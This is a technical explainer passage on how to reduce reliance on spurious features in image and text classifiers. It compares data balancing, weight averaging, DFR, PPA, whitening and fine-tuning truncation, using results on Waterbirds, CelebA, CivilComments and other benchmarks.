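They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The spurious feature in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

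On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with upsampling and upweighting, and ended no better than without balancing. Subsetting worked best on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, possibly because of the sizes of the groups.

| Group | Training images | Expected number after subsetting |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA: women, not blond | 71,629 | 12,550 |
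| CelebA: men, not blond | 66,874 | 11,717 |
| CelebA: blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |

In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the larger class also contains a small group, landbirds on water, and subsetting discards more than two thirds of them.

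Upsampling has the opposite weakness. If an epoch keeps its usual length, 20 epochs on CelebA include each blond person about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. LaBonte and colleagues believe this repetition makes the model overfit the few blond men. They trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, and well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. But choosing when to stop may require group labels.

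LaBonte and colleagues' own method mixes the two approaches by discarding only part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. The best mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, better than any of the three methods alone. On CelebA, plain subsetting remained best, at 74.1%. To choose between the methods without group labels, they used the lowest accuracy of any class on validation data, which led to the same choice on all three datasets.

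### Model size and balancing

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in earlier experiments that larger networks did worse on the smallest groups. LaBonte and colleagues found that this need not hold for pre-trained models. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five sizes of BERT, ranging from about 3 million to 100 million parameters.

With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size. The gain was up to 12 points among models large enough to fit every training example, and up to 40 points among smaller models that could not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments. The imbalance therefore still has to be addressed when using a larger pre-trained model.

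Results also varied by architecture. For ResNets on CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't make larger models improve faster. All the models were pre-trained, so measuring how much pre-training contributed would require a comparison with balanced models trained from scratch.

### Averaging with the zero-shot classifier

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and co-authors proposed in 2021, weakens the bias learned in fine-tuning by averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the zero-shot classifier:

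final weights = α × fine-tuned weights + (1 − α) × zero-shot weights.

Suppose a fine-tuned linear classifier gives the log-odds ln 4 for shape and ln 9 for setting, while the zero-shot classifier gives ln 4 and zero. The fine-tuned classifier labels an outdoor cat a dog, because its log-odds for "cat" are ln 4 − ln 9 ≈ −0.81. With α = ½, the influence of the setting halves and the log-odds rise to +0.29, so the label is now correct, as it is for any α below about 0.63.

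Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect averaging to help most when dataset bias causes the errors, because the zero-shot classifier is independent of the biased data. But that classifier may have its own biases. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the following worst-group accuracies (%) for linear classifiers on two frozen CLIP models.

| Classifier | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
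|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.2 | 55.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Average of the two | 49.8 | 85.6 | 65.9 | 80.0 |

On CelebA, averaging did much better than either classifier alone, perhaps because they fail on different groups. On Waterbirds, it did not improve on the better classifier. With ViT-L/14, its average accuracy was also identical to the linear probe's, so the selected α was presumably 1, which means no averaging. The researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even this remedy used some group labels.

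### Do pre-training and these remedies correct different errors?

If pre-training helps with new inputs and remedies such as DFR help with dataset bias, combining them should correct both kinds of error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMoW, a dataset for classifying the land or buildings shown in satellite images. The reference images date from 2002 to 2012 and the shifted ones from 2016 and 2017. Some regions have far fewer images than others, and models typically do worse on them. A robust model must handle both later years and under-represented regions, so the researchers measured the lowest accuracy across regions on the later images.

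They trained 100 ResNet-50 networks from scratch as the baseline, using random subsets containing from a quarter to all of the images. They measured the effective robustness of three alternatives: a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50, a network trained from scratch and corrected with DFR, and the CLIP model corrected with DFR. Their version of DFR trains a single last layer on all the held-out data, weighted so that each region counts equally. Pre-training and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most.

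The examples that pre-training corrected overlapped little with those that DFR corrected, and combining the methods corrected most of both sets, which is good evidence that they are complementary. An example counted as corrected if, averaged over 64 trials, the baseline often misclassified it but the new model usually got it right.

The small overlap is weaker evidence about why the two methods correct different errors, because methods that corrected unrelated errors at random would also overlap little. A more direct test would check whether DFR mainly corrected errors on images from rare regions, and pre-training mainly corrected errors on images showing changes since 2012. DFR also used the benchmark's out-of-distribution validation images, so part of its gain may come from seeing data unlike the training set. CLIP's ResNet-50 also has a slightly different architecture from the baseline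 networks.

In a second experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues built both problems into CIFAR-10. In the reference data, 80% of the images had a tint specific to their class and 20% had a random tint. In the shifted data, every tint was random and every image had a black border six pixels wide. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 to help with the unfamiliar border, and used training images whose tints were all random to remedy the bias. Such training data removes the spurious correlation completely, which developers can rarely do in practice.

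Pre-training and random tints each gave some effective robustness. Combining them gave the highest accuracy on the shifted data, but not the highest effective robustness. As in the first worked example of effective robustness, a model can be more accurate on shifted data and still score lower on this measure if it is also much more accurate on the reference data.

The corrected examples overlapped more than they did for the satellite images. We would expect this, since every shifted image has both a border and a random tint, and a model may need help with both to classify it.

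### Sixty-four images without the bias

If pre-training helps a model with inputs that its fine-tuning data do not cover, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied. A developer could then use a dataset small enough that they could remove its bias by hand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and far more women than men are blond.

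The researchers made a copy of each of 32 photographs of women with the hair colour changed, which gave 64 images in all. They prompted InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions, to give blond hair to the women who were not blond and brown or black hair to those who were. The model sometimes altered skin tone or eye colour as well, so they kept only the changes inside a mask of the hair and blurred the mask's edge to hide the join.

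They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on these images, starting from its zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond". They repeated the experiment with 64 random sets, drawn from a pool of 8,000 photographs and their edited copies, and compared the results with other training methods.

| Model and training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on CelebA | High average accuracy, very low worst-group accuracy |
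| CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA | Little effective robustness over models trained from scratch |
| CLIP fine-tuned on 64 edited and original images | High average accuracy and high effective robustness |
| Trained from scratch on edited and original images | Substantial effective robustness, but much lower average accuracy even with many more images |
| CLIP fine-tuned on 64 women, half of them blond, without editing | High average accuracy and high effective robustness |

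CelebA has 162,770 training images, so removing the bias mattered more than having about 2,500 times as much data. Pre-training mattered too, because models trained from scratch on the small sets were much less accurate. CLIP already has features for faces and hair, so it only needs the 64 images to learn which features to use.

The pairs make the spurious features useless. Consider a linear classifier that starts at zero, with blond labelled +1 and the other class −1. The first step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the sum of label × features. For each pair, this sum is

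features of the blond version − features of the other version.

Anything the two versions share, such as age, smile or background, cancels out. Without pairs, some differences would remain by chance. If half of all women smile, the difference in the share who smile between two random groups of 32 women would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited the images to remove as much bias as possible, and report that editing is more effective than balancing. But their result with 64 unedited images of women shows that simple class balancing also works well. Hair colour cannot correlate with gender in a set containing only women, so using such a set already removes the main spurious correlation in CelebA.

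The model must still recognise blond hair in men, although the fine-tuning data contains no men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy on men against accuracy on women, giving both hair colours equal weight. Models trained from scratch on the small datasets followed a line. The fine-tuned CLIP model lay above it, meaning that it was more accurate on men than the line would predict from its accuracy on women. Pre-training therefore helped with the group missing from the data, as their account predicts.

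This approach may not work for tasks where the core feature is harder to isolate. An editor can change hair colour inside a mask, but convincingly adding a tumour to a healthy scan requires knowing everything that distinguishes healthy scans from those with tumours. Pre-training must also cover the subject well, which is less likely for medical images than for celebrity photos.

Leaving out men creates a further risk. Because the images show only women, they cannot correct any link between hair and gender that CLIP learned in pre-training. Zhu and colleagues report poor zero-shot results on CelebA for other CLIP models, which suggests the risk is real, although the four-group test here would have revealed a severe failure.

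Editing can itself introduce a bias. If the original photographs are a random sample of CelebA's women, about three quarters are not blond, so about three quarters of the blond images will be edited. A model could then learn to detect traces of editing. Starting with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women avoids this.

Finally, the study used more data than the figure of 64 suggests. To choose the learning rate, the researchers trained models on 32 different sets of this size. A developer with only one set would have to choose the learning rate in some other way.

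### Inferring the groups

Several remedies are designed to find the counterexamples without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. This works if the misclassified examples are mostly counterexamples, but many may simply be difficult or mislabelled.

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses CLIP's text encoder to make the first model more biased, so that its errors identify the counterexamples better. The backbone stays frozen and the method trains only linear classifiers:

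1. Project: encode the class names as text vectors, and remove the part of each image vector that lies in their span. Train a classifier on what remains.
2. Probe: divide each class into examples that this classifier gets right and examples that it gets wrong. Train a second classifier on the full image vectors to predict these inferred groups. During training, add τ × ln (group's share of the data) to each group's score, where τ is usually close to 1.
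3. Aggregate: add up the weights of the groups in each class to get the final classifier.

The first step removes the direction for "cat" from photographs of cats, which leaves the setting as the easiest cue. The classifier then misclassifies many outdoor cats and indoor dogs, and these become separate groups. The offset in the second step stops the new classifier from favouring common groups, just as the balanced loss described earlier stops a classifier from favouring common classes.

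The last step cancels the effect of the setting. Suppose the score for indoor cats is shape + setting and the score for outdoor cats is shape − setting, where setting is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Adding the two scores gives 2 × shape.

On Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50, the first classifier flagged 80.4% of the worst group, and 44.3% of the examples it flagged belonged to that group. JTT flagged almost as much of the group, 78.6%, but only 24.1% of its flagged examples belonged to it. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

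| Method | Group labels in training data | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Yes | 73.2 (83.8) | 80.0 (92.8) | 89.7 (97.8) | 85.6 (90.8) |
| Group DRO | Yes | 75.1 (83.8) | 84.1 (89.5) | 90.8 (96.4) | 88.3 (91.2) |
| JTT | No | 61.7 (90.6) | 60.2 (79.9) | 83.6 (97.3) | 75.6 (93.3) |
| PPA | No | 84.3 (88.3) | 91.1 (92.1) | 87.2 (94.6) | 90.4 (91.0) |

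PPA did better than DFR and group DRO in three of the four columns, although those methods had the true groups. When Zhu and colleagues gave PPA the true groups as well, its worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 rose only to 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA. Its advantage must therefore come from how it trains and combines the group classifiers rather than from identifying the groups better. The projection still helps, since omitting it lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 70.0%.

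Along with these gains, PPA had an average accuracy 1.8 points lower than an ordinary linear probe with ViT-L/14. For most of the datasets, the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so PPA avoided group labels only in the training set. The exception was BAR, a set of photographs of actions in which training and test locations differ. With no validation data, PPA scored 76.8% on BAR with ResNet-50, compared with 74.4% for the zero-shot classifier and 54.9% for an ordinary linear probe.

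Zhu and colleagues' claim that PPA's final rule gives the lowest possible average error across groups needs an extra condition. The best rule adds the likelihoods p(x|group) within each class, whereas PPA adds the groups' scores, which amounts to multiplying the likelihoods. Suppose the likelihoods are 8 and 0.1 for the two groups of cats, and 1 and 1 for the two groups of dogs. The sums are 8.1 and 2, so the best rule predicts "cat", but the products are 0.8 and 1, so PPA predicts "dog". The two rules agree if shape depends only on the animal, the setting cue depends only on the setting, and shape and cue are independent within each group. Real features may not satisfy this.

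### Whitening the features

Whitening a frozen model's features, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, needs no group labels even for validation. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* explains how it helps a linear probe through the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the total of its squared weights as small as possible. That total is

Σ v_k² / λ_k.

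Here λ_k is the variance of the features in direction k, and v_k is how strongly the classifier uses that direction, measured per standard deviation. If the setting has five times the standard deviation of shape, its variance is 25 times as large, so the penalty for using it is a twenty-fifth of the penalty for using shape equally strongly. Whitening removes this advantage by making every λ_k equal to 1.

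It doesn't remove the statistical reason for using the setting. The same work derives the limiting weights for a simple model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than examples. If the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of cases and both features have noise of standard deviation σ, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the core feature after whitening is

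0.8σ² / (0.36 + σ²).

This is about 2% when σ is 0.1 but 59% when σ is 1, because the spurious feature remains useful when the core feature is noisy.

Whitening the features from a fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence. Combining whitening with DFR raised accuracy further on Waterbirds but did not change it significantly on the other two datasets.

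The method assumes that spurious features are the ones with large variance, which may not hold for negation words. If the core feature has the larger variance, whitening could make the model rely on it less. With small samples, dividing by a badly estimated small variance also magnifies noise, so the researchers adjusted the estimated variances before whitening.

### Truncating the fine-tuning update

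Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, propose a remedy for language models that takes place after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and write the difference as a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

fine-tuned weights − original weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The method keeps the largest components, discards the rest, and adds the result back to the original weights. This requires no further training. A suggested explanation is that fine-tuning puts what is generally useful for the task into the large components and weaker patterns, including shortcuts, into the small ones.

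One study tested three instruction-following models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, on CivilComments, MNLI and two other tasks with known shortcuts. For each task, it measured the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it. Keeping only 5–20% of the components reduced this gap by 23–68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. A 68% reduction is about threefold, less than the reduction of up to fivefold claimed in the abstract.

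The order of the components seems to matter. Keeping the smallest components instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random ones gave intermediate results. LoRA, which limits the update to a few components from the start of training, did not reduce the gap as much at the same accuracy. But Sun and Troitskii have not directly examined what the discarded components do.

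The reported figures come from discarding the amount that reduced the gap most while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. Finding that amount requires data with group labels, so the method avoids them only in training. Taking the best of several settings also makes the reductions look somewhat larger than a developer should expect.

Part of the benefit may come from moving back towards the original model, as in weight averaging. Sun and Troitskii show this in an extreme case by adding a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one. After fine-tuning, the smallest model relied on the marker and scored about 51% on reviews where the marker no longer indicated the answer. Keeping 5% of the update raised this to about 87%, but the original model already scored about 88%. Truncation had undone the fine-tuning, and undoing it helps only if the original model can already do the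 task.
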